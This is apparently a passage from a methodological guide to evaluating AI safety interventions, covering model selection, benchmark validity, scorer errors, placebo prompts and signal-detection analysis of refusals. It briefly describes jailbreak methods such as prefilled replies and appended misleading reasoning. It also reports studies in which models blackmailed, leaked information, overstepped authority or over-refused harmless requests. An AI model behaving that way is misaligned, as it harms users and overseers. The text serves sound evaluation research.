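Switching reasoning on made responses less safe on average. Most of the difference comes from the scoring rule, which counts a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer is unsafe. When only the final answer is scored, the average gap shrinks from 7 points to 1.5. Three models in the table got worse and one got better, but the three are all Qwen models, so only one family got worse and one got better.

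Reasoning helped much more when the attacker wrote the opening words of the model's reply. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the strongest attack of this kind succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B 35.2% of the time with reasoning off and never with it on. So reasoning appears to protect some models against one kind of attack, and to make others slightly less safe when that attack isn't used. This is narrower than the conclusion drawn from the ranking, which used each model's worst result across the reasoning attacks and covered both settings for models whose reasoning can be switched on or off.

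Pairs of checkpoints (saved versions of a model) can serve the same purpose for interventions that work by training. DeepSeek's developers trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct further on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1. Li and colleagues attacked both versions by adding misleading reasoning to the end of the user's message. The attack's success rate on AdvBench was 7.9% before the training and 58.6% after it. The starting weights matter as well. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that, among models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the one built on Llama was generally safer than a similar-sized one built on Qwen.

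Even a matched pair may differ in several ways. Distillation on reasoning examples changes the subject matter, the length of responses and their format, and any of these might weaken refusals. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) describes a more controlled version, in which safety-trained Qwen2.5 models received further training on 10,000 reasoning examples. A keyword search flagged 146, nearly all for mentioning the poison ricin in science questions, so harmful training content is unlikely to have caused any loss of safety. But a comparison with a different training set changed both the source of the examples and the tags that mark reasoning, and did not isolate response length.

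### Practical choices

An evaluator should choose model families first, then sizes and generations. The relevant family is usually the one that supplied the weights, even if the finished model has another name. Li and colleagues found that larger Gemma models were safer, while larger GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and R1-distilled models were less safe, so a suite with one size per family could make a family look more or less safe depending on the size used. If the larger models in a suite are also newer, the evaluator can't separate the effects of size and age. Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model from December 2025 had a far lower attack success rate than its 7-billion-parameter model from September 2023, but it was both larger and newer.

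To check whether a result depends on one family, the evaluator can recalculate the pooled effect with each family left out in turn. Suppose six models from one family gain 9 points each, and six models from six other families gain nothing on average. The pooled effect is +4.5 points, but it falls to zero when the large family is left out.

The same precaution applies to predicting how new models will score. *ModelLens* (2026) recommends models for tasks using earlier results. Holding out random results for testing leaves close relatives of each test model in the training data, so *ModelLens* also includes a test on whole families absent from that data. Evaluators still have to choose which families to hold out, and accurate predictions for those families do not guarantee accurate predictions for a less similar one. A separate test is needed to check whether an intervention keeps working in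 a new family.

Kinship can also affect scores through the choice of items. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual language benchmark, selected grammar questions that had tricked a panel of five models, one from each of five companies. It then rescored each company's models using only questions whose selection hadn't depended on that company's panel member. Scores rose by 0.12 for Meta's models and 0.07 for DeepSeek's and xAI's, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The effect persisted with the panel member itself excluded. A safety team that keeps only the requests its own model fails may likewise make the test harder for that model's relatives than for other models.

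Because anyone can download the weights of open models, researchers can train them, change their internal activity and repeat tests exactly. Many people use closed models, though, and researchers can access those only in the ways the provider offers. Li and colleagues ran commercial models on only two of the five datasets. One attack succeeded against DeepSeek V3.2 on AdvBench 93% of the time through one of its interfaces and 60% through another. A separate safety system blocked harmful requests to Grok 4.1 Fast and returned errors. A result for a closed model therefore describes the model together with the provider's interface and filters, and evidence from open models alone does not cover that combination.

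Providers can also change or withdraw a closed model halfway through a study. Lin cites large shifts in GPT-4's performance between its March and June 2023 versions. It helps to request a dated version, alternate between the two conditions so that an update affects both alike, and store every raw response. If a model is withdrawn before the second condition is complete, the evaluator should leave its results out of the comparison so that both averages cover the same models, but still list it among the models tested.

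### A few chosen models or many convenient ones

The easiest models to collect are free, small enough to run cheaply, and often descended from the same few sets of weights. A short list chosen for variety can therefore give nearly as much information as a long one. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, a set of five supplied, on average, 90% of the full panel's independent votes. A short list also leaves money for more test items, repeated runs, and interventions that require training each model.

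Evaluators who want a varied set of models need to look beyond which company made each one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well two models' answers compress together in one file, after allowing for length and character frequency. Answers that compress well together share more structure. From 38 models, they picked the most varied sets of five by this measure and compared them with equally accurate random sets. Under majority vote, the varied sets gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers. The method needs only the models' answers to ordinary prompts, so evaluators could use it to shorten a list of models before an expensive study. However, the benchmarks mostly tested knowledge and reasoning, and models that vary on those may not vary in how they react to a safety intervention.

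A long list of models shows better how much an effect varies, which determines the prediction interval for a new model. It also lets researchers compare sizes and generations within families, and makes it harder for them to pick, knowingly or not, the models on which an intervention works. System prompts are easy to apply, so there is seldom a good reason to stop at five models when testing them.

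The main reason to test more models is to reduce the risk of missing a reversal. Suppose an intervention makes one model in five less safe. A random sample of five unrelated models will include no such model 33% of the time, and a sample of 20 unrelated models will include none 1% of the time. But if the 20 come from four families, and the models within each family all react the same way, the chance of missing the problem is 41%, higher than with five unrelated models.

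## Choose the tests and scorers and find out what they measure

Tests can be as similar to one another as models are. If the models that do well on one test of refusing harmful requests also do well on another, running both costs twice as much as running one and reveals little more. Two tests with the same name can also measure quite different things, because a score depends on the scorer as well as the items. So an evaluator has to find out what each test measures before deciding how much more a suite of twenty tests reveals than a suite of five.

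### How item response theory works

A model that refuses 90% of the requests in a test may be very cautious, or nearly every model may refuse those requests. Item response theory, a method from human testing, estimates the model's tendency and the items' properties together. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used its two-parameter form:

$$P(x_{mj}=1)=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m-b_j)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

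Here *x*ₘⱼ is 1 if model *m* gives the response that the test rewards on item *j*, and θₘ is the model's ability. The item's difficulty, *b*ⱼ, is the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing. Its discrimination, *a*ⱼ, is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. σ turns any number into a probability.

If two models have abilities of −1 and 1, they pass an item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1 27% and 73% of the time, respectively. If the item's discrimination is 3, they pass it 5% and 95% of the time, so a single answer is almost enough to tell them apart. An item with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of −5 is nearly useless for comparing them, since both pass it at least 98% of the time.

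"Ability" is a word from exams and can mislead here, since on HarmBench it amounts to a readiness to refuse.

Some safety tests consist largely of items that almost every model passes. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found that 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on a collection of hostile dialogues from Anthropic. On such tests, percentage-point changes can misrepresent the effect of an intervention. Suppose a system prompt raises every model's ability by 0.5, and the items have a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0. A model with a starting ability of 0 would improve from 50% to 68%, and one with a starting ability of 3 would improve from 98.9% to 99.5%. The first gains 18 percentage points and the second less than 1, although the prompt raised their ability equally.

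The fitted items also make shorter tests possible. About ten items, each chosen based on the model's answers so far, reproduced the model rankings of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. However, these items are the best at separating models, and an intervention may have most of its effect on other items. An evaluator who wants to measure an effect with a short test should first check that the short test shows the same effect as the full test.

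### Eight tests and two or three abilities

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the formula to each of their eight tests separately, which gave eight ability estimates for each of 134 models. They then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could account for the correlations between the tests. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the ability estimates, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

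| Factor | Tests | Scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard (in the opposite direction) | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so a suite with both gives little more evidence about refusal than a suite with one. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01 between the two factors.

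The factors may not measure what their names suggest. AdvBench is a list of openly harmful requests and Health-ORSC is about health, so it isn't obvious why they should share a factor. But they are the only two of the eight tests that use string matching. The four tests in the refusal group all use a language model as judge, and the remaining two use other kinds of trained model. The factors therefore group the tests exactly by kind of scorer, and some of what looks like a distinct ability may come from the scoring. Scorers can't be the whole explanation, since a shared judge is unlikely to make OR-Bench-Hard scores move in the opposite direction from HarmBench scores. Rescoring the stored AdvBench responses with a language model would show whether that test then joins the refusal group.

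Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that the names summarise which tests vary together and are not validated concepts. Some of their statistical criteria indicate two factors and others indicate three, and the researchers are confident only that there are at least two.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found the same influence of scoring in a larger comparison, of 53 models on 56 capability and safety tests. It grouped the tests by what their creators said they measured. Tests of the same capability, such as reasoning, ranked the models similarly. Tests of refusal often disagreed with each other, as did tests of bias and tests of detecting unsafe content, and some correlations were near or below zero. Among pairs of tests on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject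 (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the analysis divided formats only into language-model judges and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for subject fell slightly below zero.

Tests of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, agree even less. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports a concordance of 0.10 between four such tests' rankings of 12 models, where 1 means identical rankings and four random rankings would average 0.25. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), by Wang, Han and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It ranked last on R-Judge for recognising harmless behaviour, because it labelled 96% of the harmless records unsafe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as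 safe, so a weak model can do well on it without refusing anything.

The agent tests were meant to measure different behaviours, so none of this makes them invalid. But a developer may well choose a different model depending on which test they use.

### How weights decide a composite score

A composite score averages several tests, so the same change in a model's behaviour can raise or lower it depending on which tests the evaluator includes. Suppose a cautious prompt raises a model's HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores by 10 points each and lowers its OR-Bench-Hard score by 15. The average of the three rises by 1.7 points. If the evaluator leaves out SORRY-Bench, which mostly duplicates HarmBench, the same prompt lowers the average by 2.5 points.

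Reversing the over-refusal score does not solve this. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed OR-Bench-Hard, the average correlation among the three tests rose from −0.18 to +0.78. Twenty-five well-chosen items then recovered the composite's ranking of models with a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79. The reversed composite is a much better measurement, but it measures strictness, so a model that refused everything would get full marks. With the unreversed average, models score higher for answering harmless requests, as most users would want, but the average mixes two opposing tendencies in one number. Reporting refusal and over-refusal separately avoids having to choose between the two composites.

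The effect of weights is just as large in real rankings. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) scored 121 models on 46 tests in nine areas, then reranked the top 15 under six sets of weights, each meant for a different kind of user. A hospital, for instance, would care most about privacy and false statements. The top model was not the same in all six rankings, and switching from one ranking to another reversed the order of 27% of the pairs of models. GPT-4o moved 13 places between its best ranking and its worst. Under 10,000 random sets of weights, models mostly stayed in the same broad tier, but their order within it was unstable.

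The published scores of two OpenAI models show how easily the choice of weights or tests can change which model leads. When all nine areas have equal weight, GPT-5 leads its predecessor GPT-4o by 81.8 to 78.0, even though its privacy score is 21.7 points lower. If privacy counted for more than about a quarter of the total instead of one ninth, and the other eight areas shared the rest equally, GPT-4o would lead. Without the jailbreak tests, GPT-4o would also lead, by 81.3 to 80.8, because GPT-5's overall advantage comes mostly from a gain of 39 points in that area.

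No statistical method can determine how much weight privacy should get relative to resistance to jailbreaks. An evaluator who needs a single number should choose the weights before seeing the results, explain the choice, and publish the separate scores so that readers can apply their own weights.

### A correlation across models is not an effect within a model

A high correlation between two tests shows that models with high scores on one tend to have high scores on the other. It does not show that an intervention which raises one score will raise the other in the same model. Suppose three models take a refusal test and a truthfulness test with and without a system prompt:

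| Model | Refusal, no prompt | Refusal, with prompt | Truthfulness, no prompt | Truthfulness, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 68 | 55 | 52 |
| B | 75 | 83 | 70 | 67 |
| C | 90 | 98 | 85 | 82 |

Scores on the refusal and truthfulness tests correlate perfectly across the models, both with and without the prompt. Yet the prompt raises refusal by 8 points in every model and lowers truthfulness by 3. An evaluator who had dropped the truthfulness test as redundant would have missed this decline.

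Correlations across models reflect everything that differs between those models. For example, a developer that invests heavily in safety may improve both refusal and truthfulness by separate means, but a system prompt might affect only one of them. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench contain similar requests, so an intervention may well affect both scores alike, but their correlation of 0.89 doesn't establish that.

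A negative correlation does not prove that a trade-off is unavoidable, either. In *aiXamine*, the scores for resisting jailbreaks and for avoiding needless refusals had a correlation of −0.39 across models, so models that resisted jailbreaks better tended to refuse more harmless requests. Yet Claude 4.5 scored higher than Claude 3.5 on both, with 98.5 against 70.5 on jailbreaks and 82.3 against 67.2 on needless refusals. Comparing two different models is not an experiment, but it shows that a developer can improve both scores between releases.

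The choice of models can reverse the sign of a correlation. In *BenchScope* (2026), scores on two capability tests, MATH and MuSR, correlated at about +0.5 across a leaderboard of 4,576 models but at −0.64 within a subset of 188. In a small set of models, chance alone can reverse the sign. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and recognising harmless behaviour, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation across 18 models was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

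To find out whether two tests respond alike to an intervention, an evaluator has to run both tests on several models, with and without the intervention, and compare how the results change. If the changes agree closely across models from different families, the evaluator can leave one of the tests out of later studies of that kind of intervention. A test that can be dropped from studies of system prompts may still be needed in a study of further training.

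### Do safety scores track general capability?

In 2024 there was good reason to suspect that many safety tests mainly measured how capable a model was. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using the weighted sum along which the models differed most. It captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety test, after arranging every test so that higher meant safer:

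| Test | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answering when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on a stereotype | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

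For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. Tests like ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore correlated with the capability score about as strongly as capability tests did with each other. *The bitter lesson for ai safety research*, the team's own summary, reports that about half of the safety tests were highly correlated with capability. Ren and colleagues warned that developers could present a model as safer when it was only more capable, and called this safetywashing.

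Later work supports the warning for particular tests but not as a general rule. Desai and colleagues found that scores on ethics and bias tests often correlated more closely with capability scores than with each other. One example is accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Scores on tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour, by contrast, had a strong negative correlation with capability.

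The choice of metric also affects what a test measures. On R-Judge, which asks a model to label stored records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, Wang and colleagues found that balanced accuracy correlated with a knowledge test at 0.71. The share of harmless records that a model labelled safe correlated with the same test at only 0.16, although this correlation had been 0.85 with their first nine models.

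Newer results from tests of what models do, rather than what they know, show no consistent relationship with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents will use dangerous capabilities, reports that this tendency was largely unrelated to how capable a model was. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet were both highly rated, but Gemini had one of the worst scores and Claude one of the better ones. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models behaved worse in fictional scenarios that gave them a chance to blackmail someone or leak information, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. The correlation shrank to −0.16 when they extended the set to 40 models, though the change could be due to chance. Within single companies, the correlations were sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averaged close to zero.

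A test's correlation with capability also matters less when the test is used to measure an intervention's effect than when it is used to rank models. If a system prompt raises one model's TruthfulQA score, the model's capability was the same before and after, so greater capability doesn't explain the higher score. Further training can change capability, so a study of it should include capability tests in both conditions. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the outcomes. Across models, it almost duplicates accuracy, with a correlation of 0.96. But it may isolate calibration, meaning how well the stated probabilities match actual frequencies, when someone compares calibration methods on a single model.

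### How much depends on the scorer

Most studies change both the prompts and the scorer when they move from one test to another, so their results don't show which one caused a difference. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the prompts from the scorers in five tests whose harm categories were all based on AI companies' usage policies. Thirteen open models answered every prompt once, and all five scorers then judged the same responses.

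The largest difference came from a test called ForbiddenQuestions. Its own scorer, which counts almost any answer as unsafe, labelled 97% of the responses to its prompts unsafe. The scorer from JailbreakBench, which checks for specific harmful details, labelled about 12% of the same responses unsafe.

| Scorer | Judge model | What it looks for | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Any answer to the question | 97% |
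| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | A specific and convincing answer | 45% |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | Anything ethically concerning | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | A serious breach of policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | Specific harmful details | 12% |

The middle three scorers use the same judge model, but their results range from 29% to 45%. Reporting only "we used GPT-4o-mini as judge" therefore leaves out much of what determines the score.

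Over the whole study, changing the scorer affected a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 0.155 for scorers and 0.099 for prompts. Scorers made the larger difference for 8 of the 13 models, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because their sample was small. The five sets of prompts were also probably similar, because they all came from usage policies. In a suite that tested both refusal and truthfulness, the choice of prompts could easily matter more.

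Changing the scorer or prompts had little effect on which models ranked safest and least safe. Gemma-2 stayed among the three safest, and two models with their refusals deliberately removed stayed among the four least safe. In the middle of the ranking, a model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports a similar pattern from rewording only the judge's instructions, in 12 ways. The safest and least safe of six models kept their places, while those between them changed order. On HarmBench's copyright items, the share of responses judged harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points depending on the wording.

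Agreement also depended on the kind of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared how similarly different tests ranked the models on one kind of harm with how similarly a single test ranked them on different kinds:

| Harm | Different tests, same harm | Same test, different harms |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
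| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

If the tests measured distinct harms well, the middle column would be clearly higher than the right-hand one. It was higher for only four of the ten categories, and never by more than 0.03. So even for fraud, there is little evidence that the tests measure anything more specific than a general readiness to comply. For privacy, politics and hate, a model's score on one test is a poor guide to its score on another test in the same category.

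### When a scorer's errors look like an effect

A scorer can be wrong quite often without ruining a comparison, provided that it is wrong equally often in both conditions. Let *u* be the true share of unsafe responses, *s* the share of unsafe responses that the scorer catches, and *f* the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The unsafe rate it reports is

$$r = s\,u + f\,(1-u)$$

If *s* is 0.90 and *f* is 0.05 both with and without the intervention, the measured effect is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 times the true effect, so a real fall of 10 points appears as 8.5.

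Comparisons can mislead when the intervention changes the scorer's error rates. A cautious prompt might lead a model to explain its refusals at length, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that scorers with broad rubrics may flag refusals that include explanations as unsafe. Suppose 20% of responses are truly unsafe with and without the prompt, and the scorer catches 90% of them in both conditions. If the prompt raises wrong flags from 5% to 15% of safe responses, the reported unsafe rate rises from 22% to 30%, so the prompt appears to make the model less safe when it had no effect on safety.

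Judge errors can also make attacks look stronger than they are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses 6,442 responses with human-checked labels to argue that judges that agree closely with people on fixed test sets can fail on the responses that attacks produce. An attack may then count as successful because the judge wrongly labels a harmless response as harmful.

### Picking the tests

The claim determines which behaviours need a test. For the claim that a cautious prompt makes models refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones, the evaluator needs tests of both behaviours, and a truthfulness test would be an optional extra. From there, the choice can proceed in steps:

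1. Read a few dozen items and the scoring rule of each candidate, and write down what a model must do to pass. A test that counts failed attempts as safe does not fit a claim about models declining to help.
2. Work out the score of a model that always gives the same response. On R-Judge, always answering "unsafe" earns 0.690 on the main metric, more than five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues tested. If a trivial strategy does well, use another metric or add a test on which that strategy fails.
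3. Run a small pilot without the intervention. Drop or replace any test on which most models already score above about 95%, unless the concern is that the intervention will make them worse.
4. Compare how the candidates rank models with how existing tests do. Desai and colleagues released their models' responses and scores, so someone with a new test can run it on some of the same models. If it agrees more with reasoning tests than with tests of its supposed subject, as BBQ accuracy did, its name is misleading.
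5. Keep at least two tests of the main behaviour, preferably with different kinds of scorer, and spend the rest of the budget on other behaviours. Count tests that measure the same thing as one when averaging.

Steps 2 and 3 need few resources and should come before any large run. Step 4 needs results from a few dozen models, because a correlation across only seven can take almost any value by chance.

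### Validating the scorer

People who don't know which condition each response came from should label a sample of the study's own responses, taken from both conditions and from every model and harm category. A published accuracy figure for the judge can't replace this check, because it was measured on responses from other, often older, models. With 200 safe responses per condition and a judge that has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way, which is small enough to detect a rise to 15% but not to 7%.

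Simple agreement with the labels can flatter a scorer. If 90% of responses are safe, a scorer that always says "safe" agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often people and the scorer each use each label. The constant scorer gets a kappa of 0. A scorer that agrees with people 92% of the time and, like them, labels 10% of responses unsafe gets 0.56, but it misses 40% of the responses that people call unsafe. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a language-model judge scored 54 responses and for most kinds of label did little or no better than a constant answer, even though its instructions described the expected behaviour for each item.

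The evaluator should then calculate, separately for each condition, the share of unsafe responses the scorer catches and the share of safe ones it wrongly flags. If these rates differ between conditions, the evaluator can solve the formula for *r* to get *u* in each condition, which gives a corrected effect, or have people label more of the disputed responses. Kappa alone might not reveal the problem, because a scorer can have a similar kappa in both conditions while making opposite kinds of error.

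Researchers can rescore the stored responses with a second, stricter or more lenient rubric without collecting new answers from the models. If the sign of the effect changes, they have to name the rubric in their claim. A repeat run on a few hundred items shows how much the scores vary without the intervention. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models' results differed from their earlier ones on about 3% of items with Do-Not-Answer's classifier, but on 25% with the similarity scorer used for TruthfulQA. On a test that unstable, a change in a single answer is almost no evidence about the intervention.

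## Measure what the intervention changes besides the target score

A model's refusal score can rise by 10 points after someone adds a cautious system prompt, even if the model is no better at recognising harmful requests. The model may be refusing all requests more often, including harmless ones. Any system prompt of that length might have had the same effect, or the model may have answered differently on the second run. To rule out these explanations, an evaluator needs to make a closely matched comparison and measure things that the intervention should not have changed.

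### Comparing like with like

Both conditions should use the same model version, items and settings, and should be run at about the same time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study in which the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in ChatGPT-5's long conversations reversed within two months, although the model name stayed the same.

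Using the same items also shows the evaluator which outcomes changed, which makes the comparison much more sensitive. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) test models as agents in simulated workplaces, where another model plays a user who presses the agent to overstep its authority. They ran 180 scenarios twice, first with a limit of 4 conversation turns and then with a limit of 10. Unsafe outcomes rose from 78 to 89. If these were two separate samples of scenarios, a difference that large would arise by chance about 24% of the time.

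But most scenarios ended the same way both times. The published figures imply that 17 changed from safe to unsafe and 6 from unsafe to safe. McNemar's test uses only these 23 scenarios. If the limit made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 17 to 6 would occur only 3.5% of the time. Versions of the test can disagree about significance when the p-value is close to the arbitrary threshold of 0.05. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found one pair of models whose difference had a p-value of 0.049 under one version and 0.054 under another.

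A model can respond differently to the same request even without an intervention. Models choose their words partly at random, and the temperature setting controls how much. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful requests, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. At the highest temperature, 13% to 24% of requests, depending on the model, received more than one label. At temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most likely word, 5% to 12% still did, probably because of rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge.

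Repeating each item and averaging the answers removes much of this noise. In a worked example in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), two models take the same exam. With one answer per question, the gap between their scores must reach 8 points to be statistically significant, but averaging the answers lowers that threshold to 2 to 4 points.

What Kaplan calls a null test replaces the intervention with a repeat run of the unmodified model, so the measured effect should be close to zero. Kaplan also creates changes of known strength by training models on medical advice in which a chosen share of the examples is subtly harmful. If an evaluation misses a deliberate change, its failure to find a side effect is weak evidence that there is none. A finding of "no change" should therefore include the largest change consistent with the data, such as "accuracy did not fall by more than 2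 points".

### Placebos

In a drug trial, the control group takes a placebo so that researchers don't credit the drug with the effects of taking a pill. A neutral system prompt of equal length similarly controls for the effects of having a system prompt. Suppose a model refuses 70% of harmful requests with no system prompt, 76% with a neutral prompt about formatting, and 82% with a cautious prompt of the same length. The cautious prompt adds 12 points, but only 6 of them come from its wording. A company that adds the cautious prompt to a product with no system prompt can expect the full 12-point increase, but a researcher who claims that cautious wording makes models safer can cite only the 6 points as evidence.

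*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a reminder meant to stop models from seeing false correlations with a placebo of roughly the same length, which mostly asked for a clear and properly formatted answer. Both changed internal activity linked to structure and instructions, but only the real reminder substantially increased activity linked to analytical and causal reasoning.

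Good placebos are hard to write. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced a model's earlier replies in a conversation with neutral text of exactly the same number of words, but the two versions could still differ in their number of tokens, the units that models process. A placebo can also remove too much. In the pilot for *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of how models repair code, the placebo damaged the task itself, which would have made the real prompt look more effective than it was. The study then kept the prompt's task and layout and replaced only a block of facts with empty text of the same shape.

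The natural placebo for a training intervention is the same amount of training on harmless material. Further training can weaken refusals even when every example is benign, so comparing a model only with its version from before the intervention mixes the effect of the training material with the effect of further training itself. For this reason, Kaplan trained a second set of models on correct medical advice, and found that harmful advice shifted behaviour far more than correct advice.

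### Refusing more or telling requests apart better

A model that refuses harmful requests more often may have become better at recognising them, or it may just refuse all requests more readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study memory and perception, separates these possibilities. It assumes that each request has a level of apparent danger and that the model refuses when this level exceeds a threshold. Harmful requests look more dangerous on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap.

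Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and *FA* (for "false alarms") the share of harmless ones. Then

$$d'=z(H)-z(FA),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,\big[z(H)+z(FA)\big]$$

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is 1.28. The distance between the two groups in standard deviations, *d*′, measures how well the model tells them apart. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold, and a lower value means the model refuses more readily.

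| Invented condition | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| Cautious prompt | 97% | 25% | 2.56 | −0.60 |
| More selective prompt | 97% | 10% | 3.16 | −0.30 |

With the cautious prompt, the model refuses 7 percentage points more of the harmful requests but is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If 1 request in 100 is harmful, then in every 10,000 requests the model refuses 7 more harmful ones and 1,485 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if the harm is severe enough, but we can't decide that from *d*′. The selective prompt, however, reduces harm by the same amount without causing the model to refuse any additional harmless requests.

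An unchanged *d*′ is weak evidence unless the test is large. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests per condition, and independent runs, the margin of error for the change from the first row to the second is about ±0.7, so an improvement as large as the selective prompt's could go undetected.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* applied this method to its 13 models. It tested 72 system prompts from eight families, such as "answer", "refuse" and "clarify", with three levels of clarity per family and three wordings per level. The vaguest "refuse" prompts only urge safety, while the clearest ones list conditions for refusing and a fallback for uncertain cases. The test items came from HarmBench, from XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that look unsafe, and from IHEval, which tests conflicting instructions. The signal detection analysis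 used only HarmBench and XSTest.

Prompt family explained 28.6% of the variation in *c* that the other factors left unexplained, but only 8.0% of the corresponding variation in *d*′. Clarity explained 18.8% and 1.4%, respectively. The average *c* was 0.553 under answer prompts and 0.302 under refuse prompts. At those values, a model with the study's average *d*′ of about 2.37 would refuse 81% of unsafe requests under refuse prompts instead of 74% under answer prompts, and 7% of safe ones instead of 4%.

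The choice of model mattered far more for *d*′, which ranged from 0.98 for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The top figure is uncertain because the three commercial models answered only 28 to 30 XSTest requests each. In a comparison of all 13 models on the same 28 requests, only 8 of which were unsafe, prompts still affected *c* more than *d*′.

The study compared prompts with one another and had no neutral placebo. This matters little for the contrast between answer and refuse prompts, which are broadly similar in length. It matters more for the clarity result, because the vague prompts are one short sentence and the clearest are two or three long ones, so the extra length might account for some of the added refusals.

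The scoring also affects *d*′, because every response except a refusal counts as a failure to refuse. A model that responds to a harmful request by asking what the user intends scores the same as one that complies. Across the three benchmarks, about a third of all responses were clarifying questions, rising to 47% under clarify prompts. Clarify prompts had a slightly lower *d*′ than answer prompts (2.28 against 2.46), but the scoring may have caused this rather than worse judgement.

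### Side effects of steering

Steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs, usually by adding or removing a direction associated with some behaviour. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) applied five steering methods to three small models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B). It steered the models to change refusal, hallucination or bias, then measured the effects across nine areas of behaviour with 18 datasets.

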